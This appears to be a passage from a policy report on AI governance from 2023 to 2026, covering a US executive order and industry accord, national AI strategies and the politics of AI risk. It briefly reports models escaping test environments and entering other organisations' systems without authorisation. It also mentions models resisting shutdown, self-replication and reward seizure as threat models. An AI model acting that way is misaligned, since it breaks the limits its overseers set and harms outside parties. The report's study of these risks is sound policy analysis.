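The order followed a White House summit with technology executives, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The president signed the separate two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, points out that "super intelligence"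 in the accord's title again refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
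2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The provision on unintended access followed real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. These were small failures of control, with consequences far less serious than those feared by people who worry about an AI takeover. But such failures had still been hypothetical for British officials in 2023.

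On paper, the accord is broader than the June order, although companies report to their own boards. The order defined covered frontier models by their cyber abilities alone, while the accord includes biological and chemical threats and alignment. The accord also applies during training, so companies should be monitoring models they have not yet decided to sell.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating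 them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

A public promise can still have some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that announced an outside audit and never commissioned one might be taking a risk. It would be much harder to show that a company had deceived anyone by commissioning a weak audit. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticises the accord for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The EU's code of practice also lets companies propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can reject a poor assessment.

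The accord presents catastrophic risk and loss of control as dangers, and it counts as modest action on both because it gives named companies specific things to do. Like the order, it has no separate provision for general AI. Its effect depends on whether the companies hire demanding auditors and respond to their findings, and it assigns no official to check that they do.

### From "hoax" to "too super"

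On 14 September, two weeks before signing the accord, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026).

On 4 October the president announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). Choosing an intelligence chief fits the administration's habit of treating dangers from AI as matters of national security. Giella credits Clayton's task force with recent guidance on compliance, but the article links to guidance from a Justice Department task force with a similar name. The two may be separate bodies. The announcement alone does not show that the government has acted on loss of control, which would depend on the force's instructions and staff.

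Trump sounded more cautious in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*). Giella quotes him as saying on 4 December, while defending the new name, that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that".

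Trump's tone has changed, but his later remarks do not amount to a change of mind about extinction. He does not take back the word "hoax" in any of them, and a person can want guardrails against hackers and fraud while still thinking that AI will never destroy humanity. The December remark comes closest to expressing worry about AI that is too capable, though it is partly a play on the name. Trump has also continued to describe AI as a contest. "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins", he said in remarks quoted by Hendrix, adding that there would probably be no second place.

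His opposition to robust regulation puts him closer to the White House's 2016 conclusion, that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", than the new vocabulary suggests.

### Who uses the new name

Federal agencies have mostly complied, according to Giella, but several use both terms. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its project to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed under its Office of Science have "AI" in their names.

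Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) summarises other examples reported by *MIT Technology Review*. The Pentagon used the old terms when it announced a project the day after the order, and recent press releases from the Department of Health and Human Services did not use the new ones. The National Institutes of Health posted a banner warning visitors that they might see both. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres, applying the new name to what may be quite narrow AI. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word, which a reader who knew the established meaning could take for a statement about machines far more intelligent than people.

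Some of this inconsistency comes from having to change thousands of web pages. But the president has also treated the choice of term as a matter of loyalty. On 8 October he called anyone who said "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY", while his own White House was still using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). In November, during a nationwide halt to flights, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here", Mullin replied, perhaps jokingly, before saying that nobody could rule anything out.

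Several of the accord's signatories helped spread the name. Hendrix reports that Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit SpaceXSI, that Zuckerberg used the term on an earnings call and that Huang defended it in an interview. But the industry also still uses "superintelligence" in its older sense, which is narrower than the order's. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, used it this way when he warned that it was hard to imagine how people could keep control of superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

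California rejected the change within a day. In order N-10-26, dated 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". Companies that work with both governments may now have to use different terms for the same product. Wiley warns of similar mismatches with international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

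Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected that the name was too broad. On 1 December he guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not call AI "SI", except when referring to frontier models that had met, or nearly met, what he called the "high bar" of superintelligence. Lieu cannot guarantee how his colleagues will vote, but his exception separates superintelligence from other AI, a distinction the order had removed.

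In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Such a law would need that distinction to specify which systems it prohibits. A ban based on the order's definition of "Super Intelligence" would also outlaw spam filters.

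## How far the change reached other countries

Most national AI strategies come from countries other than the United States, Britain and China, but few of those countries' governments have addressed general AI. Several of them have still acted on the risks of frontier models, by setting up a safety institute or, in South Korea's case, passing a law. Studies that compare dozens of strategies mostly miss the subject because their methods detect what governments write about at length, and a position on general AI may take up only one paragraph.

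### Comparing many strategies at once

The largest of these comparisons, the *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, covers 54 countries. Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) used software to find the main topics in each country's national plan, then added 167 documents from ministries, agencies and commissions. That makes 221 documents in total, although the summary published by the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation that worked on the report, gives 213.

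Their method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. If "classroom", "teacher" and "skills" often appear in the same documents, the software groups them, and a person then labels the group "education". The researchers ran the process repeatedly and kept the topics that appeared consistently.

The study found several clusters of countries rather than a single model that all follow. Many Latin American plans resembled Spain's, and those of a group of mostly Commonwealth countries resembled Britain's. Thailand, South Korea, Ukraine and Mauritius shared a topic about economic growth in which "agriculture" and "food" ranked high. The lists of top words for the national plans include no term for general AI. This is not evidence that governments left the subject out, because the collection covered the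 United States, China and Russia, whose plans all made general AI a research subject.

Bendob (2026), in *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries*, compared eleven countries for the Arab Monetary Fund. Three of the documents are broader digital strategies. Bendob scored terms with a standard formula:

score = (uses of the term ÷ words in the document) × log(number of documents ÷ number containing the term)

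The formula is meant to show what sets one document apart from the rest. Suppose a term appears 20 times in a strategy of 10,000 words and in none of the other ten strategies. With natural logarithms, its score is 0.002 × log(11), or about 0.005. If all eleven strategies contain the term, its score is zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Bendob's software scored only terms from a prepared dictionary, which includes "5g network", "venture capital" and "algorithmic bias" but nothing on general AI or catastrophic risk, so a strategy earned no points for discussing either. The terms that scored highest concerned digital infrastructure. Bendob also found that the better prepared a country was in some area, the less its strategy tended to stress that area, perhaps because the work had become routine. Similarly, a government may leave a safety risk out of its strategy because another office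 already deals with it.

For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read the strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They read the documents in full instead of counting words, and rated each strategy on its tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and institutional detail. All thirteen countries received the top rating for development, but only Nigeria and Morocco received it for safety, and six countries received a low safety rating.

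When African governments discussed risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They gave little attention to what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, which include concentrated power, weaker democratic accountability, dependence on foreign technology and advanced systems with harmful goals.

These ratings are better evidence than a word count that a strategy omits an idea, because a reader can recognise the idea in any wording. But the structural risk category is so broad that a strategy could count as engaging with it by discussing foreign dependence at length, without ever mentioning loss of control. The ratings also vary with the choice of document. Ethiopia's strategy rates medium to high on safety, while the country's public statements rate low.

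### Do official documents leave out general AI?

In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (2025), Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues at the Athens University of Economics and Business examined documents from eleven countries, the EU and several international organisations. They report that none of the countries' official documents addresses general AI. Britain's 2021 strategy mentions general AI, so this can't be true of all national strategies.

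Their choice of documents explains part of the discrepancy. For Britain, they used the January 2025 action plan and a House of Lords bill. For the United States, they used two April 2025 memos on how federal agencies should use and buy AI, and for China, a set of rules on algorithms and generated content. They left out the 2021 British strategy, the 2016 American research plan and the 2017 Chinese plan, all of which mention general AI.

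The finding is also wrong for two documents that Koundouri and colleagues did include. Russia's 2019 strategy, Decree 490, makes strong AI a research aim, and India's 2018 strategy defines general AI. Koundouri and colleagues counted ten keywords, such as "risk", "privacy" and "liability", but not "AGI", and their table of counts has no row for Russia. In their conclusion, they write instead that the *term* AGI does not appear in the laws they examined. That may be accurate, because officials often use other words, but it is a much narrower claim. They also acknowledge that they had no consistent working definition of AGI, which made it hard to judge whether policies address it.

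They suggest that lawmakers may consider existing laws adequate or may be waiting until general AI exists. Both explanations are possible, but a missing abbreviation is not evidence for either. A memo on government purchasing would probably leave out general AI whatever its drafters expected.

Searching for synonyms such as "strong AI" and "human-level AI" would help, but translation also causes problems. Singh and colleagues used Google Translate on some plans, and "axis" became one of the ten leading words for the Latin American cluster. It came from the Spanish *eje*, which usually means a main objective in a policy document. That mistake is easier to notice in a translation than the double meaning of the Chinese *tongyong* AI, and Korean has a similar ambiguity.

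Even a perfect word count would not show whether a document only mentions risk or requires someone to act on it. In the Athens table, "risk" makes up 0.885 percent of the words in both the EU's AI Act, a binding law with large fines, and the Australian documents, which contain voluntary guardrails and proposals. The count also doesn't show whether the risk in question is an unfair loan decision or a pandemic. Finding out requires reading the sentences around each mention to see who must do what, and by when.

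### Six countries since 2023

Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Singapore and Australia all have the money or expertise to do something about advanced AI. Their recent laws and strategies contain almost nothing on general AI, but all six governments have set up or announced a safety institute.

| Country | Document | Treatment of general AI | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI promotion law, 2025 | Silent | 2024 |
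| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Silent, though a separate research plan makes it a goal | 2024 |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Silent, but they list loss of control as a risk | 2025 |
| Canada | Strategy for the federal public service, 2025–2027 | Silent | 2024 |
| Singapore | National AI Strategy 2.0, December 2023 | Silent | 2024 |
| Australia | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Silent | Announced in 2025 |

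The labels for the two laws are the most certain. One of the other four documents may mention general AI in passing, which would change its label to "acknowledgement", but none appears to assign anyone work on it. The Canadian document covers only the government's own use of AI. Canada's entry could change, because the country consulted on a new national strategy in October 2025.

South Korea has gone furthest. Its law requires companies with very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for handling safety incidents. The threshold is 10^26 training operations, the same as in President Biden's 2023 order. Like the Americans and Europeans, Korean legislators regulated large models without taking a position on general AI.

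The South Korean government also wants to build general AI. In February 2025 it announced plans to spend about a trillion won, roughly 700 million dollars, on research towards it. If it provides the money, South Korea will have pursued general AI through its research budget and addressed some of the dangers of large models through its law. Japan still has its Moonshot goal for autonomous robots, although its 2025 law does not mention general AI. That law relies on cooperation rather than penalties. Koundouri and colleagues describe its main sanction as "name and shame", where officials disclose which developers and users have infringed human rights.

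AI safety institutes are the clearest sign that the change of 2023 spread to other countries. No government had one before Britain announced its own at Bletchley, and within about two years all six of these countries had one or had promised one. But a government with an institute is not necessarily working on catastrophic risk. Much of the research that India first assigned to its institute's partners concerned bias, deepfakes and privacy. An institute may do useful work testing chatbots in local languages without ever checking whether a model would resist being switched off.

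### Why governments stay silent

The usual explanation for poorer countries is that development comes first. A health ministry that can't staff its clinics has good reason to ask what AI can do for those clinics before asking about superintelligence. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Iluobe and Selvan add that disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit the work of existing regulators, while a diffuse future risk gives no particular official anything to do.

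Many governments also have no frontier developer to regulate. Africa produces less than 0.5 percent of the world's machine learning and large language models, according to a figure Iluobe and Selvan cite. If Benin required every company to test its frontier models for self-replication, the rule would probably apply to no domestic company, and a foreign developer could leave. The EU can impose such duties on American companies because they want access to its market, and few other markets are as large.

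The counter-argument is that these countries bear the risk anyway. A pathogen designed with a model's help can cross borders, and a system that escapes human control in California would be a problem elsewhere too. In EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues that countries differ in their ability to address the dangers and that those exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it.

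Iluobe and Selvan also think waiting is harmful, because governments are choosing infrastructure and suppliers now and will find those choices hard to reverse. They note that only one African country belongs to the international network of safety institutes, and that tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions.

A country can be exposed to a risk without having any power over it. A paragraph on loss of control in Mauritania's strategy would not change what a laboratory in San Francisco does. It makes more sense for small countries to prepare for the consequences, for example by improving disease surveillance and protecting power grids, and to work together to influence the causes. It is therefore easier to defend a small country for leaving the subject out of its national strategy than for staying out of international negotiations.

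Richer countries could also build frontier models together. In November 2025 two officials of the Paris Peace Forum signed a call for mid-sized economies to do so. The accompanying note, whose contributors include Yoshua Bengio, warns that countries without frontier models or the hardware to train them must choose between "dependence and weakness". A joint laboratory would give its members more influence but also add another competitor to the race.

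### The Paris Call

Some of these countries tried a joint declaration in November 2026. President Macron hosted the meeting in Paris on 9 November, and as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. So did ten companies:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft
- Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere and Black Forest Labs
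- Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, is not on the list of signatories. Of the six countries in the table, only Canada signed. Four research and civil-society bodies also signed, and the declaration remains open to others, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a Turkish news report.

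In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to establish a "common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The companies also committed to shutdown mechanisms and to outside testing "where appropriate". Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. It has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company can decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate. The Paris Call is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about what developers should do, but far fewer governments accepted it.

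### The UN proposal

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres made a much broader request. At the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged UN member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

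The Barbados summit also showed that governments can pursue development and safety together. Its participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that poorer countries would have a basic level of computing power. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A country with its own computing power and engineers could check some of a developer's safety claims itself.

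A Secretary-General can propose a framework but not impose one. Independent oversight would matter little unless the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, accepted it, and neither had signed even the milder text in Paris. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to nearly all of the one-year timetable.

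## Who brought about the change

By late 2026 the head of the UN was asking governments to prepare for dangers that the White House had set aside ten years earlier. Official opinion could have moved that far for five reasons:

- The models: ChatGPT and its successors showed officials what AI could do.
- Researchers and their donors: university centres and policy groups, many with money from a few rich donors, had put the case to governments since about 2016.
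- Company heads: the people building frontier models warned ministers in person.
- Ministers and advisers: a few people in office, above all in London, chose to act.
- Security and rivalry: intelligence agencies saw new threats, and governments feared falling behind a rival, usually China.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Comparing countries helps to tell them apart, because every government saw the same models, but the researchers, company heads and advisers reached only some of them. The best-documented case is Britain in 2023. On 29 March ministers called existential risk from general AI improbable, and about ten weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a world summit on AI safety.

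### London, March to November 2023

| Date in 2023 | Event | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Oxford researchers warn MPs that AI could kill everyone | Parliamentary transcript |
| Late March | Open letter calls for a six-month pause | The letter |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies | Official statement on the topics, but only a press report on who raised them |
| 30 May | One-sentence statement on extinction risk | The statement and its signatures |
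| 12 June | Sunak announces early access to companies' models | The speech |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the AI taskforce | Official announcement |
| August | Matt Clifford starts preparing the summit | Press reports and Clifford's later evidence to MPs |

MPs heard the case for alarm about AI before ministers took it up. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) records a January session, which the chair opened with questions suggested by ChatGPT. Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, then told members that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". He compared training such a system to training a bear with treats. A bear strong enough to take the bag of treats has no reason to keep doing tricks, and an AI system that learns from rewards might likewise seize control of them and keep people away. Michael Osborne,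 an Oxford professor of machine learning, called the bleak scenario realistic. Stephen Metcalfe, an MP who had started Parliament's cross-party AI group in 2016, called it unrealistic, and the White Paper came closer to his view.

In late March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. In April Hogarth, then a private investor, warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". Neither text changed policy at once. The taskforce that the UK government announced later that month was mainly meant to build British AI capability faster.

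In mid-May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked US senators for stronger regulation, and a few days later the G7 leaders, including Sunak, called for "guardrails" on advanced AI, according to Verdict. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) says they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", but not who raised them.

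The only account of what was said at Sunak's meeting with the company heads is a press report, TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. They said Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If this is right, Sunak raised the risks himself, without the company heads having to press him.

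But the Center for AI Safety published that declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, since all three executives signed it, or the sources may have mixed up two conversations. The official statement shows that existential risk was on the agenda by 24 May, but nobody who wasn't at the meeting can be sure who persuaded whom.

Sunak gave a public reason in a speech on 12 June, which TIME quotes: "The very pioneers of AI are warning us". By then, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic". New technology explains little of this sudden alarm. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the White Paper, and no company released a clearly better model before Sunak announced the summit. Officials may have needed time to take in GPT-4, but the larger change between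 March and June was that many more prominent people were talking about extinction.

### Hogarth and Clifford

The taskforce seems to have turned to safety slightly before Hogarth's appointment on 18 June, which is often taken as the turning point. The statement on the Downing Street meeting had already included a promise that the taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety". Still, Sunak chose an investor who had publicly warned about the destruction of humanity, when he could easily have found another if he were interested only in capability. Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, an arrangement the UK government modelled on its Covid vaccine taskforce. The terms required him to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

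Clifford, who ran an investment firm for start-ups and chaired the government's research agency ARIA, had been involved for longer. According to a TIME profile, Clifford helped design the taskforce that spring, when governments had no established channel to OpenAI or Anthropic. The IET, a professional body for engineers, reported that in June Clifford called even the short-term risks "pretty scary", and then objected to headlines claiming that AI might kill many people within two years. DIGIT, a technology news site, later reported that Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave, had been appointed to prepare the summit.

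A week after the summit, Clifford explained the thinking behind it in evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on their 2024 models. More spending reliably produced more capable models, but even their makers could not predict what new abilities would appear. Sunak therefore wanted governments to meet before the 2024 models came out. This argument relied on a forecast about the next generation of models rather than on what ChatGPT could already do, and other leaders could have made the same forecast.

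In *Matt Clifford*, a later ChinaTalk interview, Clifford said that much of what happened in 2023 resulted from Sunak's belief that there was "a limited window of time to act". He had also been surprised by how few other countries had begun to build expertise in government. Clifford worked for Sunak and so has a reason to give him the credit, but other evidence supports his account. Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, an article for the British think tank the Institute for Government, also treats the summit as the prime minister's personal bet. Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other countries to accept the words "catastrophic harm", and the final declaration contains a similar phrase.

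Fear was one motive, and the benefits of leading on AI safety were another. Clifford wrote just before the summit that Britain's lead in safety was already attracting talent and investment. Almost three years earlier, Simon Beard, a researcher at CSER, the Cambridge centre, had made a similar case in evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021). He argued that leading on global risks could give Britain a place on the world stage after Brexit and bring in talent and "political and cultural capital". These benefits were attractive to a prime minister with a weak economy and little time before an election.

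### Researchers and their donors

The British researchers were also close to Parliament. Lords Rees and Browne, both connected with CSER, sat on the Lords committee that heard Beard complain that the national risk assessment looked only at the immediate future. Eight months later the National AI Strategy promised to assess long-term risks.

No document proves that the first event led to the second. But ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, and there is no public sign that company heads were warning British ministers about extinction. The researchers are the only group known to have been making this argument in Westminster at the time.

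In Washington the network was larger and had more money. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The organisation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) listed its grants:

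- $97 million, in 2019 and 2021, to CSET at Georgetown University
- $15.5 million, in April and May 2023, to RAND, for work on AI and biosecurity
- $5.2 million, in late 2022, to the Center for AI Safety, which went on to organise the statement on extinction
- nearly $3 million, in 2022, for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technical experts in government.

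By October 2023, more than a dozen fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

Money and access do not show that anyone changed their mind, but Politico found one senator who described how testimony affected him. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, testified to a Senate panel about existential risks that September. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The following year, Romney and three other senators published a framework for reducing extreme AI risks, which Wasil and Durgin quote. This is a rare case in which an argument can be followed from a grant to a witness and then to a legislator's own proposal. However, Romney credited the testimony of several witnesses, and the framework was not a law.

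### Did donors and companies steer policy to suit themselves?

Some critics go beyond alleging influence and say that the donors and the leading companies used fear of extinction to get rules that would protect those companies, or to distract governments from rules they would dislike. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner later repeated the charge in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licences for advanced AI to entrench the few companies able to obtain them.

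The donors had ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. A senior Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work rather than an investment, and Moskovitz pledged to give away any profit from Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most. Horizon said it did not choose fellows for their beliefs, but Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", while also valuing a diversity of views.

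Some versions of the charge are exaggerated. In a newsletter for Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Horizon was "covertly wielding influence", but it listed its fellows and their placements on its website. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described people who think AI "will become conscious and wipe out humanity", a misunderstanding that Nate Soares had tried to correct in 2016.

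The failure of licensing suggests that the network's money, staff and famous chief executive were not enough to control the outcome. Alstott circulated a licensing proposal in April 2023 and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff members. Altman had publicly supported licences, and a Horizon fellow worked for one of the two senators proposing them. But Congress did not adopt licensing, and President Biden's order that October did not include it. The companies also disagreed with each other. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

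The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raises a better objection. It argues that the focus on existential risk drew attention away from enforcing existing laws against companies. It adds that Altman lobbied against a minor safety provision within fifteen months of calling regulation "essential". This reversal makes it hard to treat his warnings as disinterested, and it also counts against the idea that companies consistently planned to get themselves regulated. They may have backed rules they expected anyway, then opposed them once they no longer had to support them.

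Politico also claimed that researchers linked to effective altruism "largely dominate" British AI policy. The Center for AI Safety was one of the taskforce's first partners. But the dealings over access to models suggest that the government was dependent on the companies rather than captured. TIME reports that officials asked the companies for their model weights, that the companies flatly refused, and that officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. Clifford told MPs instead that officials had "not asked at this stage" for full weights because their tests did not need them, but may have meant only the later negotiations. Either way, the government got the kind of access the companies were prepared to give, and the companies promised not to log its tests.

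### Many scientists held the same view

The usual reply to the charge of capture is that many scientists with no stake in these companies were worried too. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the extinction statement. Hinton had left Google weeks earlier, partly to speak freely. A grant can pay for collecting signatures, but it doesn't convincingly explain why Bengio and Hinton signed.

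Some researchers in China also raised concerns about extreme risks from AI. Wasil and Durgin found that Bingxing Fang, a security engineer at Guangzhou University, had warned in 2020 about AI systems that might harm people to protect themselves. Scientists from Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default, and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua University, signed a joint statement with Bengio on existential risk. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their findings show that such views existed in China but not how common they were.

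These scientists were not entirely independent of the Western debate, however. When Clifford visited Beijing before the summit, researchers there presented a list of risks that included "autonomous replication". Clifford was struck by how much the list resembled a post on an effective altruism forum, but did not know how far one had caused the other. Scientists may read the same papers even if they don't share donors. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that companies invented the fear, but the donors may still have strengthened it and brought it to ministers sooner.

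### Do stories about AI change policy?

Some scholars look for influence in how people talk about AI rather than in grants and meetings. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifestos and argue that each camp presents the future as more or less fixed, which narrows the range of policies that officials consider. For example, if people expect superintelligence to escape control, expert-led oversight and international limits seem natural, while a law on biased hiring software seems irrelevant. They did not check what any official did after reading the manifestos, and claim only that such stories have "the potential" to enter policymaking.

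They also summarise a study by Bakiner (2023) of 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act. Companies, campaigners and other groups described the problem in different, often conflicting ways, and frequently disagreed with the lawmakers about what AI's characteristics meant for the law. The findings do not show which account prevailed.

Shared wording, such as "non-aligned" in the British strategy and the Bletchley phrase in the EU's law, is firmer evidence that officials adopted a particular way of describing the danger. But that description did not determine the policy, since the British attached an assessment to it and the EU attached a legal duty.

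### Why other governments responded differently

In Europe, ChatGPT mattered more than any individual. Governments had argued inconclusively for a year, but ChatGPT led the European Parliament to propose duties for foundation models within months. Europe could move that quickly because it was already drafting the AI Act. This probably accounts for more of the change than most of the five explanations, though it is not one of them. Several governments opposed the new duties and softened them, but did not stop them. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that scholars who study present harms influenced the Act. That fits the Commission's first draft, but not the later rules on systemic risk, which owe more to people worried about loss of control.

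China's reasons are the hardest to establish because its leaders rarely explain them. The Politburo's sentence on general AI came soon after ChatGPT, which suggests that the models prompted it. The warnings about AI seizing control came from a standards committee, so Chinese scientists and security specialists probably wrote them. Rivalry also affected diplomacy. Clifford found Beijing surprisingly ready to discuss safety in 2023 and thought one reason was that China felt "very behind" at the time. If China had believed it was ahead, it might have seen less point in coming to Bletchley.

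The United States in 2025 provides the clearest test of who brought about the change. The models had improved, the same scientists were still worried and the same donors still had their money, yet the federal government revoked its reporting duty and left loss of control off its main list of dangers. Rivalry with China cannot explain the timing, since it was already intense under Biden. The president and the people around him had changed. One of them, the White House AI adviser David Sacks, blamed public hostility to AI partly on a donor-funded "doomer industrial complex". Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum saw unprecedented risks in AI.

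Security concerns explain why tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons survived under Trump, but donor-funded people had helped build the expertise behind them. Jason Matheny, for example, was CSET's founding director, worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House and then led RAND. Careers like his make it difficult to separate the researchers' influence from that of the security agencies.

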